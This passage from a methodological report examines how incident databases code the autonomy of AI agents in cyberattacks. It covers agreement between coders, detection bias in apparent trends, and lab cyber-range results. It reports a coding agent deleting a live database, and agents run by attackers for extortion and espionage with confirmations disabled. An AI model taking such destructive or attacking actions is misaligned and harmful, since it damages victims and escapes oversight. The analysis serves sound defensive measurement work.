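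*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) includes a template for incident reports with an optional entry for the AI system's "maximum autonomy level". Read literally, this puts every attack with Claude Code at the top level, because its users can switch to full automatic approval. An attack in which the operator approved each command would get the same code as one in which the operator left the agent to run unattended.

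### Coding the event

Three schemes from 2026 instead code what happened in the event. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI later caused. It codes 9,001 incidents from three public databases and matches 1,901 of them to company filings from before and after the incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 487 disclosed events, most of them involving AI agents that acted through tools. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 695 incidents to classify how interactions between people and agents fail.

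Allmendinger and colleagues use the OECD's levels and add "unknown". The coder identifies the act through which the harm occurred, then determines who stood between that act and the people harmed. The person harmed never counts as the human in the loop. An organization counts only if a person there reviews each case, so an automatic rule that suspends accounts is coded as out of the loop even if a manager approved it.

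Kumar and colleagues use their own four levels of autonomy: assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. They code each incident by the highest level of independent action the system showed, regardless of the maximum the product advertises. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a live database. They code this incident as semi-autonomous because the agent ran several consequential commands without approval for each, but within a task a user had given it. A bot that kept choosing and publishing posts with no human check counts as fully autonomous on their scale.

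Wang and colleagues sort incidents into only two levels, based on the role people held at the moment of failure. At the low level, the user takes part in each contribution the agent makes. At the high level, the agent leads, and the user only delegates, approves or observes. They don't use finer levels because incident reports rarely describe approval requirements or background activity consistently enough.

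Different schemes use the same names for different levels of autonomy. The OECD classes an agent that acts only after its user approves as having "low" autonomy, while Wang and colleagues class it as "high". Merging data from the two without recoding it would put the same arrangement at opposite ends of the scale.

### Who assigned the codes

Researchers usually report agreement between coders as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance alone would produce.

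Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to code every incident and supply a quotation for each label. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents. Opus's agreement with a human coder on 100 incidents was a kappa of 0.92 across the labels. The two models' agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.66 to 0.92, but the paper lists figures for only five labels, and autonomy is not one of them. Opus's overall kappa is not much evidence about autonomy, because it could be high even if one label were coded poorly. Two models from the same company may also make the same mistakes.

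Two members of Wang's team independently coded 139 incidents for autonomy and reached a kappa of 0.95. If that sample had the same mix of levels as the full set, they disagreed on only three incidents. This agreement is very good, but the coders had only two levels to choose from. They had also written the codebook themselves, over more than sixteen rounds of revision, so newcomers would probably agree less often.

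Kumar and colleagues give no agreement figures. One curator decided the labels, and a second person who could see those labels checked all 487 records. As they acknowledge, this kind of check can catch errors but can't measure whether two people would independently choose the same label.

| Scheme | Levels | Coders | Agreement on autonomy | Incidents at each level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allmendinger and colleagues | OECD's four, plus "unknown" | Two models, with a human check | Not among the listed figures | Not among the reported results |
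| Kumar and colleagues | Four | One curator and one reviewer | None | 83, 25, 169 and 59, from lowest to highest |
| Wang and colleagues | Two | Two authors | 0.95 | 453 low, 242 high |

The counts for Kumar and colleagues cover the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted as an agent.

### Harm at each level

Among those 336 records, the share involving real harm, as opposed to a demonstrated weakness, rises with autonomy, from 8 percent for both assistants and approval-gated copilots to 24 percent for semi-autonomous systems and 54 percent for fully autonomous ones. These figures alone don't show that autonomy makes agents more harmful.

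Kumar and colleagues warn against this, and their own counts support the warning. Of the 336 records, 242 are weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated, and only three of those involved real harm. Such records make up 92 percent of the assistant group but only 44 percent of the fully autonomous group. Without them, the shares with real harm are 6 of 7, 2 of 2, 40 of 52 and 30 of 33, so most of the pattern disappears. The remaining samples at the two lower levels are too small to support any conclusion.

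Wang and colleagues found all 12 of their failure types at both levels of autonomy, though in different proportions. High-autonomy cases made up half of the 38 incidents in which users couldn't tell what the agent was doing, but only 18 percent of the 224 in which users couldn't tell where information came from. These counts include only incidents that reached the public record, so they don't show how often each failure happens.

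Allmendinger and colleagues break their results down by type of risk, by who suffered the harm and by where it arose, but not by autonomy. Their public data includes the autonomy codes, so others could tabulate them. For studying attacks, all 9,001 incidents are a better starting point than the 1,901 that remained after exclusions, because malicious use accounts for 43 percent of the full set but only 8 percent of the smaller one. Many malicious incidents were excluded because the records named no company that had provided or deployed the AI.

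### One campaign coded as a whole and by phase

The 2025 espionage campaign, GTG-1002, gets different codes under different rules. If the code reflects the most independence the system allows, the campaign is out of the loop because it used Claude Code. If the code reflects the highest independence shown in the event, it is probably semi-autonomous, like the Replit case. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, it is high because the operators mainly delegated and approved. Under Allmendinger and colleagues' rule, the code depends on whether the operators approved the theft before or after the data left the victim's network, which is unclear from Anthropic's account.

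Coding each phase separately gives more information. The table applies the OECD's levels to the agent's most consequential act in each phase.

| Phase | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Human support | People chose the targets and built the scaffold |
| Reconnaissance | On or out of the loop | People reviewed the findings only after the agent had mapped the targets |
| Finding weaknesses | In the loop | People approved exploitation |
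| Credentials and movement | In the loop, at least for sensitive systems | Anthropic describes the approval in two ways |
| Data collection | In the loop, or on or out of it | It is unclear where the data was when people reviewed it |
| Documentation | On or out of the loop | The agent kept records throughout |

Labeling the whole campaign "in the loop" would hide that the agent surveyed its targets without asking, and labeling it "out of the loop" would hide the human approval before exploitation. The phase codes show that people were involved at the start and at several approval points, and that the agent worked between them.

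In the credential theft that Google described in September 2026, the early phases would be coded "human support" at most, and the later ones "on the loop" or "out of the loop". A single code for the whole theft would be "out of the loop". GTG-1002 might get the same code if the stolen data left before the review, even though its operators came back to make decisions, while the operators in the Google case apparently did their part at the beginning.

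Analysts can compare phase codes across incidents only if they use the same list of phases for every incident and enter "unknown" where the record lacks information. A campaign with many targets needs a row of codes for each target, or at least separate rows for successful and failed attacks. In the GTG-1002 campaign, for example, attacks on most targets never reached the later phases.

### Testing whether two coders agree

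Before anyone compares incidents on such a scale, two people should independently code the same sample. Suppose they each code 100 intrusions with the OECD's levels and get these results.

| | Coder B: support | Coder B: in | Coder B: on | Coder B: out | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: support** | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Coder A: in** | 2 | 22 | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| **Coder A: on** | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
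| **Coder A: out** | 0 | 2 | 5 | 33 | 40 |
| **Total for B** | 10 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on the diagonal, which adds up to 8 + 22 + 6 + 33 = 69 intrusions. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. If both had assigned levels at random but used each level as often as they did here, the expected agreement would be:

0.10 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.31

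Cohen's kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.69 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.55

Allmendinger and colleagues describe their range of 0.66 to 0.92 as "substantial to almost perfect", so 0.55 is too low for publishing a comparison that depends on the exact level.

In the table, nearly half of the 31 disagreements are between "on" and "out", as expected, because an operator who watches and never intervenes usually leaves no trace. If the coders merge those two levels, they agree on 84 intrusions, and kappa rises to 0.70. If they also merge "support" with "in the loop", leaving only two levels, kappa is 0.75. Wang and colleagues also accepted fewer levels in return for better agreement, which is probably the right choice for attacks unless the operator's own records survive.

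Kappa can also be low when raw agreement is high. Suppose two coders each rate the human as out of the loop in 95 of 100 intrusions and in the loop in five, but they pick different sets of five. They agree on 90 percent of the intrusions, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5 percent by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero. The coders have no shared idea of what a human in the loop looks like. A sample of published AI attacks could easily be this lopsided if the most autonomous ones get the most publicity, so it is worth including some ordinary, human-led intrusions.

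### What a level leaves out

Suppose nine campaigns with no human in the loop hit one company each, and a tenth campaign, whose operator approves every break-in, hits 1,000. Ninety percent of the campaigns have no human in the loop, but they account for less than 1 percent of the victims. Kumar and colleagues' catalog has this problem because it counts each campaign as one record, whatever its size. They caution readers not to assume that equal numbers of records mean equal numbers of people affected.

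Two incidents at the same level can also differ in what the agent decided. The agent in Unit 42's July report chose which software to attack. An agent that follows a playbook with nobody watching is at the same level, although the operator made most of its choices in advance. The top level also has no upper limit on how long an agent runs unattended, so a one-hour run and a 34-hour run are rated the same.

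Reporting the number of victims, the longest stretch without human involvement, and who chose the victim, objective and method would recover much of what the level leaves out. These would fit on one line beside the level.

### When the operator is also the supervisor

Most of these schemes treat a person in the loop as a safeguard. If someone at Replit's customer had been required to approve the deletion, the database would probably have survived. In a deliberate attack, however, the person who approves the agent's actions wants the harm. A lower autonomy level then means that the operator had to spend more time on the attack and probably knew more about what the agent was doing, not that the system was safer.

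Some coding rules also become ambiguous when applied to attacks. Allmendinger and colleagues reserve "out of the loop" for acts that nobody reviewed or could have stopped. A victim's security team can often stop an intrusion, but counting its members as supervisors would make almost every attack on a well-defended company look supervised. Only people on the attacker's side should count, as the rule about the person harmed suggests. Allmendinger and colleagues also define human support as a person's act, "with the system as a tool in their hands". Any crime could fit that description, so for attacks it is safer to use this level only when a person carried out the act.

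Wang and colleagues' definition of failure is harder to adapt because it requires a breakdown between a person and an agent. When an agent steals exactly what its operator ordered, no such breakdown occurs, so there is no moment of failure at which to code the operator's role. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the public site for the catalog by Kumar and colleagues, lists attacks, misuse and campaigns under a single "in the wild" heading. Researchers using that category to study criminal operators would first have to separate attacks that people ran with agents from attacks on somebody else's agent.

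The simplest solution is to record intent separately from autonomy. Allmendinger and colleagues do this, with one field for whether the harm came from intended use or misuse and another for who misused the system. Perset and colleagues also use separate entries for misuse. An analyst can then compare autonomy levels among deliberate attacks without mixing in accidents.

The Hugging Face breach shows why both fields are necessary. No operator had ordered the attack. A coder should record that separately from whether OpenAI's staff were on the loop or out of it, which depends on how closely anyone was watching in July.

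## Testing whether a rising trend is real

Consistent coding makes two incidents comparable, but to show a trend, investigators must also have found and chosen incidents in much the same way in each period. Since August 2025, public claims about AI-run attacks have seemed to show growing autonomy, from a human-directed extortion scheme to an attack with no human involvement. Some of that growth may be real, but these claims aren't enough to establish it. They come from different observers, who counted different things and often published a case because it was new.

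### The public sequence

The sequence usually starts with an extortion case from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The report describes a criminal who used Claude Code against possibly 17 or more organizations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude searched for weak remote-access systems, collected passwords, chose which data to steal, worked out ransom amounts from the victims' financial records and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

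The operator gave Claude Code standing instructions in a file it consulted throughout, including preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets. But Anthropic called the file only a guide and wrote that Claude still made "both tactical and strategic decisions". Anthropic's Jacob Klein went further, saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *vibe hacking is now a top ai threat*.

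Three months later, Anthropic contrasted the same case with the espionage campaign it had just uncovered, writing that in the extortion case "humans remained very much in the loop directing operations". Both descriptions could be true if the operator sent frequent prompts while Claude carried out the steps and made many of the choices. But in the August report's simulated example of Claude's working notes, the operator had disabled confirmations. If the real notes were similar, Claude wasn't waiting for approval of each action, and the operator was not in the loop in the strict sense.

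The choice of description matters because this case is the starting point of the supposed rise. The sequence starts near the top, with little room to increase, under the August wording, but it starts low under the November wording. Anthropic published no count of steps or decisions for the case that could show which wording is more accurate.

| Claim | Who made it, and from what evidence | What it describes | Occasion for publishing |
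|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 extortion case: humans "in the loop" | Anthropic, from its own logs | Who directed the work | A contrast with a newer case |
| 2025 espionage campaign: 80 to 90 percent | Anthropic, from its own logs | "Tactical operations", with no stated unit | The first campaign of its kind that anyone had reported |
| Mexican government breach: 75 percent | Gambit, from the attacker's servers | Remote commands | A technical report by a company that sells security services |
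| exploit_agent: no human in the loop | Google, from a staging server | Approvals between finding a flaw and breaking in | A regular threat report that announced a first |

The two percentages in the table fall, from 80–90 percent in September 2025 to 75 percent the following winter. This doesn't show that attacks became less automated, and the apparent rise deserves the same caution. "No human in the loop" is an autonomy level, so placing it at the top of the sequence treats it as 100 percent of something Google didn't count.

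Publishers' interest in firsts would make automation appear to rise even if it were not changing. Suppose ten incidents, each automated to a different degree, come to light in random order. The first sets a record, the second has a one in two chance of beating it, the third has a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9. If only the records make the news, readers will see about three incidents on average, each more automated than the one before.

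Following one observer over time avoids some of these problems. Google has published regular reports on attackers' use of AI, but they describe the change mostly in words. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that AI let malware run commands "devoid of human supervision". Its main example was a program that operates a victim's Android phone. Its November claim about exploit_agent was about a different activity, finding flaws and breaking in, but a reader who followed only the wording would see the same milestone twice, six months apart.

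One of Google's figures can be compared over time because the unit and the observer stay the same. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise is reasonable evidence that attackers are exploiting more such flaws, or that Google is finding more of them. The counts don't measure how many of the attacks an agent ran.

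### A year of banned accounts

The closest thing to a time series on AI-assisted attackers comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compared the first six months with the second. The study uses one observer and one scoring method, and includes ordinary cases as well as spectacular ones.

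The study includes only accounts that Anthropic detected and banned. Each account's record also had to contain enough detail for the researchers to map its activity onto MITRE ATT&CK, the shared catalogue of attack techniques. The 832 accounts in the study are a subset of those Anthropic banned that year, which are in turn a subset of those attackers used. The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched it to techniques in the catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

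They then gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score, which is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, threat intelligence about the account, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's capacity to enable the harm, and an interface that allows automation, such as Claude Code |
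| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers and investigators |

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they want to know which accounts deserve attention. Their example is an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a working worm. That user gets 0 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, which makes 50 by addition and 0 by multiplication. Because the parts are added, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, and an account that has written malware can score well above zero even when no victim has been found.

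The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. If each half contained about 416 accounts, the margin of error on this 22.6-percentage-point increase is less than seven points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The accounts' uses of Claude changed much less. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed largely the same. Activity shifted modestly from preparation towards work inside victims' networks. For example, attempts to list the accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9 percent, while phishing (deceptive messages used to get in) fell by 8.6 percent.

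A modest rise in scores can move many accounts over a threshold. If the scores in both halves follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average has to rise by only about 0.58 standard deviations for the share of accounts above the threshold to go from 33.5 to 56.1 percent. With a standard deviation of ten points, that is less than six points on a 100-point scale. Publishing the average score for each half would show the size of the change more clearly than the share above the threshold does.

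Only 54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used Claude to move between machines inside a network, which people usually associate with autonomous attacks, while 560 used it to develop malware. The 54 scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted a high score as well. The 6.5 percent covers the whole year, so it doesn't show a trend. Since 80 percent of the accounts used Claude Code and so few moved between machines, access to an agent is a poor indicator of an agent-run attack.

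### Why the score is not a work share

Unlike a work share, the risk score does not include a count of steps. Threat and impact make up 65 of its 100 points, and they mostly concern the attacker and the consequences. If a beginner let an agent carry out 95 percent of an attack on a hobby website, and a skilled group used Claude for 20 percent of the work in an attack on a hospital, the group would almost certainly get the higher score.

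A rise in the score could therefore mean that attackers were more skilled, had clearer intent or chose more important victims, with no change in Claude's share of the work. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score, the ranking of the accounts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order). This is good evidence that skill doesn't determine the ranking, but it doesn't separate Claude's contribution from intent and impact.

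The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign, GTG-1002, scored the maximum of 100, although Anthropic puts Claude's share of the tactical work at 80 to 90 percent. They used 30 techniques, which is above the median, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many and several low-risk accounts used more. Across all accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the score is 0.27, which accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in scores.

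Guru and colleagues attribute the score of 100 to the operators' use of an agent to link techniques into a single operation. This probably made the campaign unusual, but the formula has no component that measures autonomy itself. The campaign also received the maximum scores for threat and impact, and a group that broke into government systems in several countries would score high on both with much less automation.

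Guru and colleagues describe one intrusion in that campaign in which the final download to the attackers' machine was "human-directed", although it went through the agent's tools. The agent would then have carried out the step, but a person would have decided on it. In this intrusion at least, a person seems to have decided on the theft before the data left, which Anthropic's original report left unclear.

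### What the catalogue of techniques cannot record

All 13,873 observations fitted a category in MITRE ATT&CK, but the catalogue has no entry for an agent that chains the phases of an attack together, decides what to do next and acts without a person. It lists methods, not who applied them. An attack in which a person used 30 techniques by hand over two weeks would have the same profile as one in which an agent used the same 30 overnight.

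A count of techniques can stay flat while autonomy rises sharply, so the unchanged median of 16 doesn't show that autonomy stayed the same. The count is also a weak measure of the attacker's skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled accounts used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

Anthropic is discussing new categories with MITRE, which maintains the catalogue. New categories would help investigators describe attacks, but they could also create a false trend. If an entry for autonomous orchestration appeared in 2027, recorded cases would jump from zero that year because analysts had started looking for them. To compare 2027 with 2026, analysts would have to apply the new entry to the 2026 cases too.

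### How better detection can create a trend

Suppose attackers launch 1,000 attacks in each of two periods, and agents run 100 of them each time, so the true agent-run share is 10 percent in both. Investigators detect 10 percent of the other 900 attacks in each period. They detect 20 percent of the agent-run attacks in the first period and, after learning what to look for, 40 percent in the second.

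| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-run attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Agent-run attacks detected | 20 | 40 |
| Other attacks detected | 90 | 90 |
| All attacks detected | 110 | 130 |
| Observed agent-run share | 18% | 31% |

The observed share rises by 13 percentage points with no real change. It is also too high in both periods, because investigators find agent-run attacks more easily than others. This may well be so in practice, since Google's analysts think that automated attack tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces, as Otto reports. For a true share p, and detection rates a for agent-run attacks and b for others, the formula is:

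Observed share = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The calculation is easier with odds, the ratio of agent-run to other attacks. The observed odds are the true odds multiplied by a/b, where a and b are the detection rates for agent-run and other attacks. If the true odds are 1 to 9, or 10 percent of attacks, an a/b of 2 gives observed odds of 2 to 9, or 18 percent, and an a/b of 4 gives 4 to 9, or 31 percent. An analyst who knows a/b for each period can divide it out without knowing the absolute detection rates.

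The same calculation works for Anthropic's study. The odds that an account was at medium risk or above rose from 0.50 (33.5 to 66.5) to 1.28 (56.1 to 43.9), a factor of about 2.5. If Anthropic had become 2.5 times better at finding and documenting these accounts relative to low-risk ones, that would explain the whole rise. If it had become 1.5 times better, the share in the second half would have been 46 percent without the improvement, so a little over half of the rise would remain.

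Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, and the timing makes this quite likely. The second half of the study began around September 2025. The month before, Anthropic wrote in its report on the extortion case that it had begun to develop a classifier tailored to that kind of activity and another new detection method. Both would presumably have caught more accounts that used Claude inside victims' networks, which tend to score highest. But better detection can also make the measured rise smaller if it mostly catches more beginners.

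Guru and colleagues also cite the shift towards work inside victims' networks as evidence that the rise is real. But the shift was measured in the same accounts as the scores, so a detector that was more likely to flag accounts doing such work would produce both the shift and the higher scores. Some real increase is still likely, because models became much better at this kind of work during the same year, but the study can't establish how much of the 22.6 points it explains.

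A provider could do better by keeping its old detectors running alongside the new ones and recording which of them flagged each account. In the invented example, if the old detectors would have caught only 20 of the 40 agent-run attacks in the second period, the share based on them alone is 20 of 110, or 18 percent, the same as before. But attackers learn to avoid old detectors, so this check can hide a real rise. Reporting the share both with and without the new detectors would at least give a range.

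Security teams may change how they label attacks as well as how they detect them. If they start recording whether an attack involved AI, the number of AI-run attacks in their files will grow even if they detect the same attacks as before.

### Laboratory series

Laboratory tests avoid the selection problem because the testers choose the task and run every model on it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges for such tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents its hardest range so far, Zero Energy. Each model started with access to the network but no login details, and had to gain control of the Windows systems in the research division. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted way in.

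| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These run counts come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), whose title refers to the fastest run. Because the starting point and goal were held fixed, the differences between the models are good evidence of a rapid gain in ability. Twelve successes out of twelve would have less than a 5 percent chance of happening if the true success rate were below about 78 percent.

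The agent's work share is 100 percent in every run, including all the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol, because no person helps. Work share is therefore useless in this setting, and the useful measures are success rate, time and cost. In real campaigns people do help, so an agent with modest ability can still have a high work share. The 2025 espionage campaign supposedly reached 80 to 90 percent months before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

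The tests measure what models can do, not what attackers do with them. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which attackers using the public products would face. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other limits. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and a setup error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

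Attackers could also achieve more than these results show. AISI noted that the models might have done better with a stronger scaffold, more money to spend or a person steering them. Its tests also left out the advantage that a human attacker would gain from working with such a model, which is probably the most relevant quantity for the campaigns of 2025 and 2026, because most of them combined an agent with a person.

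Laboratory series also stop showing gains in success rate once models solve the test every time. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported in July that models were improving faster than the benchmarks for measuring them. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time. The range can now separate better models from GPT-6.2 Astra only by speed and cost, and a harder replacement will start a new series. The successes on The Last Ones in April and Zero Energy in December came from different tests, so they can't form a single curve.

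AISI's other measure, the time horizon, should last longer. It estimates the length of the security tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long human experts need for them. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. The estimated annual growth thus rose from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold in three months, even though a single observer was measuring controlled tasks. Newer models have since beaten the revised projection.

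Such series are most useful for checking claims about real attacks. A rise in ability makes a rise in agent-run attacks more plausible, particularly once the ability reaches models that attackers can run privately, without a provider's safeguards. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones, and it has since measured a smaller gap. It cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability. Attackers may also choose not to use all the autonomy an agent offers. An operator with one valuable target has good reason to approve each step, however capable the agent is.

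### A minimum reporting format

Anyone who publishes a figure for a campaign can make it usable in later comparisons by reporting seven things with it. The example in the table adds details to the invented case of a victim whose systems recorded 1,000 commands.

| Field | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What counts as one step, including how the count treats failures and ordinary tools | One command, failures included; launching a scanner counts as one |
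| Numerator | The agent's steps, with direct evidence and inference kept apart | 600 that match the provider's logs, 250 inferred from rapid, specific corrections |
| Denominator | All steps on the same basis, and the phases they cover | 1,000 commands, from entry to theft |
| Visibility | The records available, what they miss, and how the case came to light | The victim's systems and one provider's logs, without the operator's machine; a new classifier flagged the account |
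| Checkpoint list | Each known human decision, with what the person saw, how long they took and whether they refused | Chose the victim; approved the theft in four minutes from a list of databases; no known refusals |
| Range | The lowest and highest shares that fit the record | 60 to 100 percent |
| Coder | Who classified the steps, and how often independent coders agreed | Two analysts, with a kappa of 0.8 on a sample of 200 commands |

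By this standard, Anthropic's figure for the espionage campaign lacks a unit, a numerator and a denominator, and Gambit's figure for the Mexican breach lacks a clear denominator.

The visibility field is the most useful one for judging trends, because a reader who knows that a new classifier found most of the later cases can allow for it. An organization that publishes figures regularly should also report how many cases it examined in each period, including the unremarkable ones. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the attacks changed or the organization changed its view of what was worth publishing.

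Ranges will often be too wide to show a rise between two campaigns. If the agent's share was 60 to 100 percent in one campaign and 85 to 95 percent in a later one, the later agent may have done more or less of the work than the earlier one. If the earlier range had been 30 to 50 percent, the later agent would clearly have done a larger share. Several such differences in the same direction, among cases that the same detectors found, would be good evidence of a trend.
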